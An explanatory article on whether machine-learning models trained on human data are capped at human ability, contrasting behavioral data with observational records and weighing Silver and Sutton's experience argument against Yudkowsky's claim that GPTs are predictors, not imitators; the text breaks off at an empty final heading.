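# Human behavioral data, recorded observations of the world, and the argument that AI trained on human data stops at human level

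## Two kinds of training data and what a human-level cap means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each example usually pairs an input with a training target, which the program (the "model") has to predict from the input. For a model that sorts photographs, the input is a photograph and the target might be the word "cat". For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the targets.

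Most of the training data for the best-known AI systems came from people, who wrote the text, labeled the photographs and played the chess games. Some researchers infer from this that a model cannot do better than the people who produced its training data, a limit called the human-level cap.

The argument is that a model trained to predict what people do scores best in training by doing exactly what they do. Any departure from their behavior counts as an error, even when it is an improvement, so training pushes the model to match the people in the data but not to surpass them. On this view, more data or a larger model only makes the copy more faithful. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, conclude that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training software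 agents from their use, likewise says that a fixed archive of human data limits an agent to the abilities of the people who supplied it. Specialists in imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions in given situations, accept much of this as a result of how the method is designed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that the trained agent is not generally meant to outperform its expert, though they also list methods with added components aimed at doing so.

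The argument for a human-level cap assumes that the training target is something a person did, but often it isn't. In behavioral data, the target is something a person chose, said or judged. In an observational record, the target is something the world determined, such as a measurement, an outcome or a program's output, even if a person wrote it down. A radiologist's verdict on a scan is behavioral data. The weight a nurse reads off a hospital scale is an observational record, because the nurse did not choose the number.

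### What a prediction objective converges on

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. When a model outputs probabilities, the usual choice is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target that actually occurred. Averaged over the data, it splits into two parts, an identity that *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states for language models:

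$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \text{constant} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of targets given inputs in the data and $\pi$ is the model's distribution. The constant measures how unpredictable the targets are, and no model can change it. The other term measures the gap between the two distributions and reaches zero only when they match. So a model with enough data and capacity converges on $P$. If 70% of players in some chess position move the knight and 30% move the bishop, the perfect model assigns those moves 70% and 30%, whichever move is better.

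For targets that are numbers, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. A Columbia University lecture gives the best prediction in two steps: someone who must guess without seeing the input should guess the overall average, and someone who sees the input should guess the average among cases with that input. Write that second average as $\eta(x)$. The expected loss of any predictor $f$ is then

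$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \eta(X))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(\eta(X) - f(X))^2\right]$$

Better training shrinks the last term but doesn't change the one before it. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) identifies the unchanged term as the expected conditional variance, which is how much targets vary among cases with identical inputs.

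The remaining error is the noise floor, which no predictor can remove because the input does not determine the target or because someone measured the target imprecisely. Statisticians call it the Bayes loss. Meilă (2022), in *Lecture II*, defines it as the minimum loss over all possible functions from input to prediction, and adds that it is a property of the problem, not of any model or learning algorithm. It is usually above zero, though she gives telling written English from written Japanese as a problem where it is probably zero. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that mislabeled samples and measurement noise can introduce errors that may be impossible for any classifier to correct.

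These statements describe a limit that real models only approach, so they are a better guide to the direction of training than to the behavior of a particular model. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of language models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with how often each token follows a given string in their training text. On a sample weighted toward strings that recur, the match was almost perfect for 20% of cases, and it generally improved with scale. Many of the misses came from strings that occur only once or twice, where the raw frequency is a poor estimate that a model should not copy. But the models were also far off on some strings with more than 10,000 occurrences, mainly where many continuations were plausible. All the models tested are small compared with current commercial systems.

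What the limit implies depends on the target. Suppose it is a person's choice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work through the case of several experts who label the same kind of input in equal shares. The model converges on the average of the experts' distributions. Since the expected score is linear in those probabilities, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. A perfect fit therefore reproduces people's choices, errors included, and never beats the best of them. (The proof covers a model that draws its answers at random from the learned distribution. A model that always gives its most probable answer follows a different rule, and with it some of the chess models in the same paper outplayed everyone in their data.)

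When the target is a measurement, any person, committee or other program that sees the same input is also a function from inputs to predictions, perhaps with some randomness. The Bayes loss is the minimum over all such functions, so none of them can beat the perfect fit on average. This doesn't depend on the skill of whoever took the measurements. It does require that the competitor has no extra information, that the cases come from the same population, and that the same loss scores both. Some person may already achieve the Bayes loss, in which case the perfect fit would only tie with them.

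### The same scans, labeled twice

To illustrate the difference, suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, each with a radiologist's reading and a biopsy result. The two agree on 850 of the scans. Suppose also that the scans fall into three groups, and that nothing in the images distinguishes the scans within a group.

| Appearance of the scan | Scans | Cancer on biopsy | Radiologist's call | Radiologist's errors | Most accurate call | Errors of that call |
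|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 500 | 15 | harmless | 15 | harmless | 15 |
| Unclear | 200 | 80 | cancer | 120 | harmless | 80 |
| Clearly suspicious | 300 | 285 | cancer | 15 | cancer | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 380 | | 150 | | 110 |

A model that learns the radiologist's readings perfectly calls every unclear scan cancer, because she does. It matches her readings 100% of the time and the biopsies 85% of the time, the same as she does. Training it on ten million more scans labeled with her readings would leave it at 85%.

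A model trained on the biopsy results, given enough scans of this sort, learns that 40% of unclear scans turn out to be cancer. If it has to choose the likelier answer, it classifies these scans as harmless and reaches at most 89% accuracy. The remaining 110 errors are the noise floor, caused by information missing from the scans. A different kind of scan might lower that floor, but a larger model would not.

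The second model hasn't necessarily beaten the radiologist. She may call unclear scans cancer on purpose, since a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy. (Meilă gives the example of an HIV test where a false negative counts 100 times as much as a false positive.) If a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the radiologist's 15 misses and 135 false alarms total 285. The "most accurate" calls miss 95 cancers and total 965. A model that learned from biopsies can do better by reporting its probabilities of 3%, 40% and 95%, so that a doctor can flag anything above about 9%, the break-even point at those weights. The resulting calls are identical to the radiologist's, so the model ties with her at the lowest achievable total.

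### Who or what fixed the target

A dataset's type therefore depends on who or what determined the values the model has to predict, not on who entered them.

| Data | Who or what fixed the target | Kind | What a perfect fit gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | The player | Behavioral | The moves such players make, blunders included |
| Essay grades | The grader | Behavioral | The grades such graders give |
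| Protein coordinates | The shape of the molecule, as an experiment measured it | Observational | The best structure prediction that the input allows |
| Temperatures | The atmosphere, through a thermometer | Observational | The best forecast that earlier readings allow |
| Program outputs | The computer that ran the code | Observational | The correct output, if the code leaves nothing to chance |
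| Case notes | The clinician, for wording and diagnosis; the patient's body, for lab values and what happened next | Mixed | Different things in different sentences |

The purest behavioral case is probably Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues adapted in 2025 to predict human decisions. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that Centaur's training drew on more than 10 million choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Centaur is supposed to predict people's mistakes, so a version that outscored its human subjects would be a worse model of them. Essay grades raise a different problem, because there may be no independent way to show that a grader is wrong, as a biopsy can for a radiologist. "Better than the grader" therefore means little until someone names another measure of a good essay.

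Many cases mix the two kinds of data. A chess transcript ends with a result, which the rules settle if the game ends in checkmate, but a resignation is a player's choice. In what Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call implicit imitation, the model sees the situations an expert passed through but not the expert's actions. In a film of a driver, physics determines where the car is one second later, given the steering, but the driver chose the steering. The biopsy result in the example also depends on human judgment, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. Her report is much closer to the fact than the radiologist's, but a model trained on her reports still learns her errors.

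Silver and Sutton raise the hardest of these cases, a person's report of pain or of whether a cake tasted good. They count a report of the taste as a signal from the environment because it records a consequence, whereas an expert who approves a recipe before anyone has baked it is making what they call a human prejudgement. Judged by who fixed the target, the report falls between the two kinds of data, because it comes from a person but describes an event that nobody else could observe.

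### Experience

Both kinds of data exist before training starts, whereas an agent generates experience by acting and observing the results. Silver and Sutton expect experience to overtake human data as the main source of progress. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

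Experience resembles an observational record in that the world determines what follows an action. But an archive holds only what somebody happened to try or measure, while an agent can try something that nobody in the archive did. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) offers a small-scale comparison. Its agents learned from expert demonstrations and also from the results of trying other actions at the points the experts had reached. On WebShop, a simulated online store, agents trained this way with one eighth of the demonstrations did better than agents trained by imitation on all of them. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, half were enough. These results are evidence that trying things adds information that demonstrations lack, but they compare two ways of training a model, so they are not evidence about human level.

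An archive of thermometer readings does not clearly fit either category in Silver and Sutton's contrast between human data and experience, because no person chose the values and no agent generated them by acting.

### Better than whom

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on the baseline. A pocket calculator is superhuman compared with an unaided person, but people don't treat it as a counterexample to a human-level cap on AI. At least three baselines are in common use: an unaided person, an expert with the usual tools, and the best existing method, which may involve no human judgment when it makes a prediction.

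The human-level cap is measured against the people who produced the training data, and their skill can be low. Zhang and colleagues count a model as successful if it outperforms the best expert in its training data. If those experts are weak players, a chess model can pass that test and still lose to a decent amateur.

The same baseline makes little sense for observational records. The people who read the thermometers for a temperature archive may have had no skill at forecasting, so forecasting better than they could is no achievement. Hardly anyone can forecast next week's weather unaided, or work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Weather models and AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, are better compared with the best existing methods.

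Tools and extra information matter as much as skill. The radiologist in the example scored 85% from the scan alone. With the patient's history and last year's scan, she might well pass 89%, the most any model could reach from the single image. The noise floor depends on the input, so the 89% limit would not apply once she had the extra information.

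## The case that human data limits a model to human level

The best-known argument for a human-level cap comes from David Silver and Richard Sutton, two specialists in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Silver had a central part in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Sutton, who once taught him, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an eight-page position paper with no experiments, they make several claims about human data. These claims rest on different reasons, and not all of them imply a human-level cap.

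### Imitation, supply and discovery

Silver and Sutton grant that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They write that imitation "in isolation" "likely cannot" go further, which leaves room for exceptions and for imitation combined with something else. Later in the paper they drop the hedge and write that agents trained in the current human-centered way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". One good counterexample would refute this stronger claim, but the hedged claim could still be true despite several.

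Silver and Sutton also argue that AI developers have used up most of the data that can still improve a strong agent, or soon will. The supply of such data shrinks as models improve, even if people keep writing, because a model that has surpassed a textbook's author has little left to learn from the textbook. Silver and Sutton therefore want data that improves along with the agent, and they expect agents to outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figure or citation. Running out of data also wouldn't limit models to human level in particular, since they could stop improving below or above it.

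Almost by definition, existing data also can't contain written accounts of discoveries nobody has made yet, such as new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs. But it may contain the material those discoveries come from. A new theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks, and a pattern can sit in old measurements for decades before someone notices it.

To show how human data could limit a model, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on the reasoning and expert answers of past eras. An agent from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. One from 1,000 years ago might reason in theistic terms, one from 300 years ago with Newton's mechanics and one from 50 years ago with quantum mechanics. They argue that people moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising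 their principles in light of the results, though physicists still use quantum mechanics. Without that contact with reality, they write, an agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The example is persuasive partly because the imagined training set contains only thoughts and expert answers. Suppose it also contained a scribe's list of the dates of lunar eclipses. Eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years, whatever the scribe believed about them, so a model trained to predict the next date could become better at it than he was. It might still explain an eclipse by saying that a spirit had swallowed the moon. The example is mostly about explaining, which a model can do badly even when it predicts well.

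### The rater's ceiling

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and their judgments become the reward. Silver and Sutton call these judgments prejudgement and write that relying on them usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

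Suppose a health agent can recommend two plans for better sleep, and its reward is an expert's score. The expert gives the familiar plan 8 points out of 10 and the strange one 3, but the familiar plan would add 20 minutes of sleep a night and the strange one 45. Training raises the probability of whatever scores higher, so the agent learns to recommend the familiar plan, and more training makes it recommend the better plan even less often. Training can't correct this because the reward doesn't include anyone's actual sleep. If the reward were measured sleep, the agent would learn to prefer the strange plan once it had tried both on enough people.

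This ceiling depends on what the rater can recognize, which may be well above what the rater can do. If the expert had never thought of the strange plan but saw its merit when she read it, she would score it highly, and the agent would learn a better plan than she could have demonstrated. Similarly, people can often check a proof that they could not have found. The rater argument therefore sets a looser limit than the imitation argument, and it doesn't support the claim that agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

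Silver and Sutton would replace these judgments with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant might use the user's resting heart rate, a language tutor might use exam results, and an agent working on global warming might use carbon dioxide measurements. Their list of grounded signals also includes sales and "likes", which are people's choices. Their distinction between judging an action in advance and measuring its effect therefore differs from the one between behavioral data and observational records. An agent rewarded with likes can discover posts whose popularity no expert would have predicted, but it learns only what people like.

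### AlphaProof as evidence

Silver and Sutton's main example from recent AI is AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and generated a thousand times as many of its own. A formal proving system checks each proof mechanically, so one that no mathematician would have thought of counts as much as a conventional one. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and Silver and Sutton write that it eclipsed human-centered approaches.

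AlphaProof's result is good evidence that a program can start with a modest number of human proofs and develop something stronger, but weaker evidence that the human proofs alone would have limited it. For comparison, they cite tests of language models on olympiad mathematics, but those models differ from AlphaProof in much more than where their proofs came from. A copy of AlphaProof trained only on the hundred thousand human proofs would be a better comparison, and they don't report one. A silver medal is also below the level of the best contestants, so the result doesn't show a program surpassing the people it learned from.

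Silver and Sutton's examples of superhuman results come mainly from games, including backgammon, Go, chess and poker. One of the programs they cite, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games. They concede that this line of work did not extend from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world, but they expect agents to take that step soon, given large numbers of grounded signals. They also note that physical experience takes time, since nobody can complete a drug trial overnight.

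### Sutton's interview and Patel's reply

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system able to continue trillions of tokens of internet text must have built a model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that the next token is itself something that happens, and that the model adjusts when its guess is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, whereas a model of the world would have to predict what the world does in response.

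Sutton concluded that language models have no ground truth, meaning no fact that could show a reply to be right or wrong. A chess program has one because its goal is to win. Patel asked whether human data could at least provide a prior, an initial belief that later experience corrects. Sutton said no, because a belief has to be about something that can turn out true or false. But he accepted that once an agent has a reward, people can give it prior knowledge, since the agent can then check what they told it. He also accepted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to fail. But historically, he said, methods that scale with computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge, as he had argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He speculated that this happens because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

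Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, agrees that text prediction teaches a model what a human was likely to say, but thinks it matters more whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. He borrows a comparison between human data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. Fossil fuels are finite, but Patel argues that nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. He points out that models first trained on human text won gold at the olympiad and wrote working applications after further training on problems with checkable answers. He says that training from scratch could not have achieved this, though he cites no experiment that tried it.

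AlphaGo supports Patel more directly, because it started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero, a successor that started from scratch, became stronger. AlphaProof likewise learned from human proofs first and then from its own. Patel hasn't shown that pure imitation can pass human level, and he doesn't claim to, but AlphaGo shows that starting from human data need not limit the finished system to human level. The remaining dispute is over whether starting from human data is worthwhile. Patel concedes a good deal here, since he expects that if language models reach general human-level intelligence first, the systems they build next will follow Sutton's vision.

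Sutton also set mathematics apart, telling Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". This difference makes AlphaProof a less useful guide to medicine or materials science, where ideas can't be checked as quickly and easily as a proving system checks a proof.

### What they have said since

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). He considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Two of his investors, Huang and Lin, summarize the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan goes further than the 2025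 paper, whose showcase example began with human proofs, and so far it is an aim as investors describe it.

Sutton, who has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, has been more conciliatory about human data. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies. Javed had no objection to any amount of training before release. Their main complaint was that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change once people start using it. That complaint is about when a model learns, so it would apply equally to a weather model that had stopped training, however well it forecast.

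In the same conversation Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", because whoever writes the program that generates it can capture only a tiny part of the real world. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To generate useful data for it, a company would first need experts who already understood the problem. So human knowledge could limit a model through a simulator even if the model never imitated anyone. The 2025 paper was less critical of simulators, and counted a materials simulator's tensile strength figures as a possible grounded reward.

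### Whether the argument covers records of the world

Silver and Sutton's paper does not mention AlphaFold or learned weather models in its text or its 45 references. The closest example it gives is DeepMind's 2016 announcement that its AI had cut the bill for cooling Google's data centers by 40%, which the paper lists among the successes of reinforcement learning. The omission follows from the paper's contrast between human data and experience, since an archive of measurements does not clearly fit into either category.

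Much of what "Welcome to the Era of Experience" says about observation counts against extending the human-level limit to recorded observations of the world. The paper calls for agents to "collect observational data" and use it to overturn mistaken human ideas. It also suggests that a health assistant could build a world model that predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep will change after a recommendation. A footnote adds that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. On this view, data that includes people is harmless, provided the agent learns from what happens around them and doesn't treat their behavior as the correct answer.

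Sutton made a similar concession when speaking to Patel. He said that someone who builds a model of the world has ground truth, because they predict what will happen and then see what happens. He also complained that a language model learns from examples of the right action, something "that will never be available during its normal life". Tomorrow's temperature and a protein's structure are not examples of what a person did. The temperature becomes available whether or not anyone wants to train on it. The structure meets Sutton's standard less easily, because someone has to run an experiment to find it.

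The claims about imitation and about raters therefore don't apply to observational records. When the target is a barometer reading, there is nobody to imitate, and the loss depends only on how far the forecast is from the reading, not on any expert's opinion of it. The claim about supply applies only in part. Archives of measurements are finite too, and some are expensive to extend, but they stay useful after a model surpasses the people who compiled them. A temperature written down in 1950 can still be used to correct a forecaster far better than the person who recorded it. As for discoveries, an archive may well contain regularities that nobody noticed, though it can't reveal what nobody measured.

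Silver and Sutton also argue that agents must act and observe the results. This is a separate argument about what passive records leave out, and it could be correct even for a model that already forecasts better than any human. Sutton's description of language models is easier to dispute, because human text contains a good deal that its writers did not choose. For example, a reporter chooses how to describe a football match but not its final score.

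## The case that predicting human-written text has no human cap

People type a lot of text that they don't make up, such as football scores. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky used such text to argue against a human-level cap on language models, including OpenAI's GPTs. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty of that task isn't capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

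### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Some words are hard to predict without understanding the subject. In the lecture *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) compares two passages that each have a word or symbol missing. The first is the opening of a 1909 algebra book, which describes a monkey, and a reader can only make reasonable guesses about what is missing. The second is a proof from a geometry textbook. Most mathematicians could tell that the missing symbol names a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. But the textbook's author had that understanding too, so this example only requires the predictor to match the author's understanding, not exceed it.

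Predicting text can take more work than writing it, as in Yudkowsky's example of prime numbers. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, smaller one first. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and types "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to work out that 89 comes next. The smaller factor can't exceed the square root of 8633, which is about 92.9, and there are 24 primes below that. If the predictor tries them in order, it finds 89 on the 24th division, while the writer needed only one multiplication.

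Factoring lowers the cross-entropy loss. A predictor that understands the list but can't divide might spread its probability evenly over the 24 candidates, which gives a loss of ln 24, or about 3.2. One that can factor puts almost all its probability on 89 and has a loss near zero. Training therefore pushes the model toward factoring, even if the person who made the list doesn't know how to factor.

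The list is hard to predict because the product comes before its prime factors. If the page read "89, 97, 8633", nobody could predict which primes the writer would pick, but predicting the product would then take one multiplication. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no one knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT won't predict a list with primes that large, but uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more capable than whoever produced the text.

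His second example involves hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from a text and that are very hard to turn back into that text. A person can produce a realistic pair of hash and text by choosing the text, computing its hash and writing the hash first. A predictor that reads the hash first has to work out the text from it.

Yudkowsky extends the point to mistakes. A person can make a slip without effort, but predicting which slip she will make takes detailed knowledge of her. An actress who reproduces every slip need not be as error-prone as the person she plays. People also spend hours or days writing text that a model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token, which Yudkowsky puts at perhaps 200 sequential steps for GPT-4.

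A model that fits people's choices perfectly also reproduces their blunders. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about the ability needed to predict which blunder comes next.

### Text whose content people did not choose

Lists of primes and hashes are rare, so the argument matters more if it also covers ordinary text. An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, gives the example of chess games between copies of Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player. A model needs to play about as well as Stockfish to predict the moves, even if a person typed the games onto the internet. The post also describes how someone could use that skill by giving the model a heading that announces a game between two Stockfish engines, followed by the moves so far, and then playing whatever move the model predicts. This example raises the cap but doesn't remove it,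 because a model that predicted Stockfish's moves perfectly would play exactly as well as Stockfish.

The post describes the internet as written by "the entire universe", with people as the part that touches the keyboard. A commenter gave the results sections of scientific papers as an example, since scientists wouldn't have run an experiment if they could already predict its result. Yudkowsky also mentions results sections, along with news stories that report events nobody could have foreseen.

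How much forecasting such passages require depends on the text before them. Many papers give the main finding in the abstract and many news stories give it in the headline, so a model that has read that far can copy the answer. When the preceding text leaves the outcome open, even the best possible predictor can only give the right odds, because of the noise floor.

A model predicting medical notes has many chances to forecast, since doctors often record events in the order they happened. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* A patient becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day in the hospital, and the note continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the next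 word is "normal". Its loss on that word is about 1.6, compared with 0.36 if the word had been "elevated". Training then slightly weakens whatever in the model favored "elevated". The model had to predict a lab result that the doctor only had to copy down.

This example bears directly on Sutton's objection, in his interview with Patel, that language models predict what a person would say and not what will happen. In the ammonia sentence the two coincide, because a careful doctor writes whatever the lab found. (The doctor's judgment still helps the model. Doctors order an ammonia test when they suspect certain problems, so the fact that someone ordered one is itself a clue.)

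Daniel Reeves restated the argument in 2026, in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using a medical example he credited to Yudkowsky and Soares. In his version, doctors write up cases of a disease that none of them understands, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever. The doctors only wrote down what happened, but Reeves argues that a model has to build a theory of the disease to predict their notes more and more accurately. He concludes that there is "no clear ceiling" on how smart language models could get, though he doesn't claim they are already smarter than people.

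Reeves's argument is weaker where it moves from prediction to theory. If 180 of 200 notes about coughing bat farmers go on to mention a fever, a model can learn to assign a 90% probability to "fever" just by counting. A theory helps when a patient doesn't resemble the earlier ones, for example a cave guide with a rash. Even so, the counting model may predict better than the doctors, who had no expectation at all, and it wasn't limited to what they understood.

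### Brahe's records and Kepler's orbits

*Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* retells a famous case of someone finding more in a dataset than its author knew. In 1576 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe persuaded his king to build him an observatory. Over the next twenty-odd years he used naked-eye observations to compile the largest and most precise record of planetary positions at the time. He believed that the Sun circles the Earth and that the other planets circle the Sun.

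Johannes Kepler, who had joined Brahe in 1600, took over the records after Brahe's death. He first tried a circular orbit for Mars, but his best one disagreed with some of Brahe's positions by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler trusted the measurements more than the circle, and in 1609, after about ten years of work on Mars, he published the finding that its orbit is an ellipse.

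A model trained on Brahe's opinions would place the Earth at the center, but a model trained on the planetary positions he recorded would get a lower loss by predicting elliptical orbits than circular ones.

But the positions alone would give the model no reason to treat the Sun as stationary. The planets appear in the same directions from Earth whether the Earth circles the Sun or the Sun circles the Earth and carries the planets with it. Only a tiny yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions distinguishes the two, and no instrument of the time could detect it. A model could therefore predict Brahe's tables perfectly and still be wrong about whether the Earth or the Sun moves.

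Kepler's success proves that the information was in the records, but not that a machine would find it, since Kepler proposed and rejected hypotheses by hand. Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, tried a version of Kepler's problem on ChatGPT Pro. He simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun, a planet and a pole star, about ten times more precise than Brahe's, and told the model that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment so that it couldn't rely on what it knew about astronomy. After 67 minutes the model had considered something equivalent to two planets circling a sun, but it never reached ellipses. Panchekha suspects he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the readings were angles on a sphere. This was one attempt with one model, which was analyzing data in its prompt rather than training on it.

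A 2026 experiment, *Can a language model discover heliocentrism?*, trained language models mostly on prose. The first was tiny, with 110 million parameters, and learned only from astronomy texts written before Copernicus. It sometimes produced phrases about the Earth moving, but the surrounding text was incoherent and didn't amount to a discovery. The second, Qwen2.5-7B, had almost certainly been trained on modern astronomy before it was trained on the old texts, so it couldn't have settled the question either way. The old texts mainly record what astronomers thought, so the experiment tests learning from behavioral data. It also bears on the claim, which Patel attributes to Sutton's side of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a language model trained on data from 1900 couldn't come up with relativity. But the first model was so small that its failure is weak evidence about what a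 large one would do.

### A hard task and a limited learner

Yudkowsky went beyond his examples when he called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a task harder than being a human. A commenter on his post objected that the comparison makes no sense. They said that perfectly predicting the signals in a person's retina is just as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, yet people get by with imperfect predictions. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks. He was answering people who say that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text.

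The examples show only that training on human-written text doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability. If some passages take more than human ability to predict, a model with human ability can still reduce its loss, and training still pushes it to improve. This argument needs no experiment, but whether any real model gets that far is an empirical question. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* concedes this, since a model's architecture may not be able to contain a good chess engine. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that nobody knows whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific progress.

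One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's post used a variant of rock, paper, scissors to argue that the difficulty of a task can reveal little about what a program trained on it has learned. In this variant, each player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, without learning anything about encryption. Similarly, a model can train on text full of products of large primes and never learn to factor them.

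There is good reason to expect this from any model with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation before each token. It makes sense for such a model to learn whatever lowers the loss most for the resources used. One commenter notes that hard passages sit in a "sea of easier sequences". For many hard ones that occur repeatedly, memorizing the answer takes fewer resources than learning to work it out. Yudkowsky mentions the 200 steps to show how hard GPT-4's task is, but they are also a reason to think that it will fail at the hardest parts.

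Still, those limits have no particular connection to human ability. Williamson gives a common form of the scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how a model's loss falls as it gets larger and trains on more data:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $L_\infty$ is the entropy of the text, below which the loss cannot fall. The remaining letters are constants. No term in the formula corresponds to human performance, so the formula gives no reason to expect progress to stop at that level. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so if only a small share of the text involves forecasting the results of experiments, the loss can keep falling while the model gets no better at such forecasts.

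Language models already predict the next token better than people do. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared the two on text from a collection of web pages. Even small models such as GPT-2-large did better than people, both in how often their first guess was right and in how much probability they gave to the token that came next. GPT-2-large plainly wasn't superhumanly intelligent, so superhuman prediction doesn't imply superhuman intelligence.

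Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute most of language models' advantage over people at predicting the next word to memory. Many readers can't complete the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" because they never learned that it was Tupelo or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas some models train on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model can also recall a word exactly from thousands of words earlier in the same text. These abilities are superhuman and come from human-written data, but knowing more facts than anyone alive doesn't necessarily make a model better at working out something new.

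*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about the 2022 result, arguing that a model can beat people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning. It attributes certain failures to next-token training and not to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. So some of the limits may come from how developers train these models, even if the data contain enough information.

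Another complaint about Yudkowsky's post is that its title claims more than his argument supports. He argued that the training task is prediction, but the title calls the trained models predictors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the difference by comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Likewise, a model shaped by next-token prediction needn't work by thinking about tokens. Alexander uses this against people who dismiss language models as mere word predictors, but it also limits Yudkowsky's argument, because we can't infer what a finished model has learned from the demands of its training task.

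### Abilities that do not show in the output

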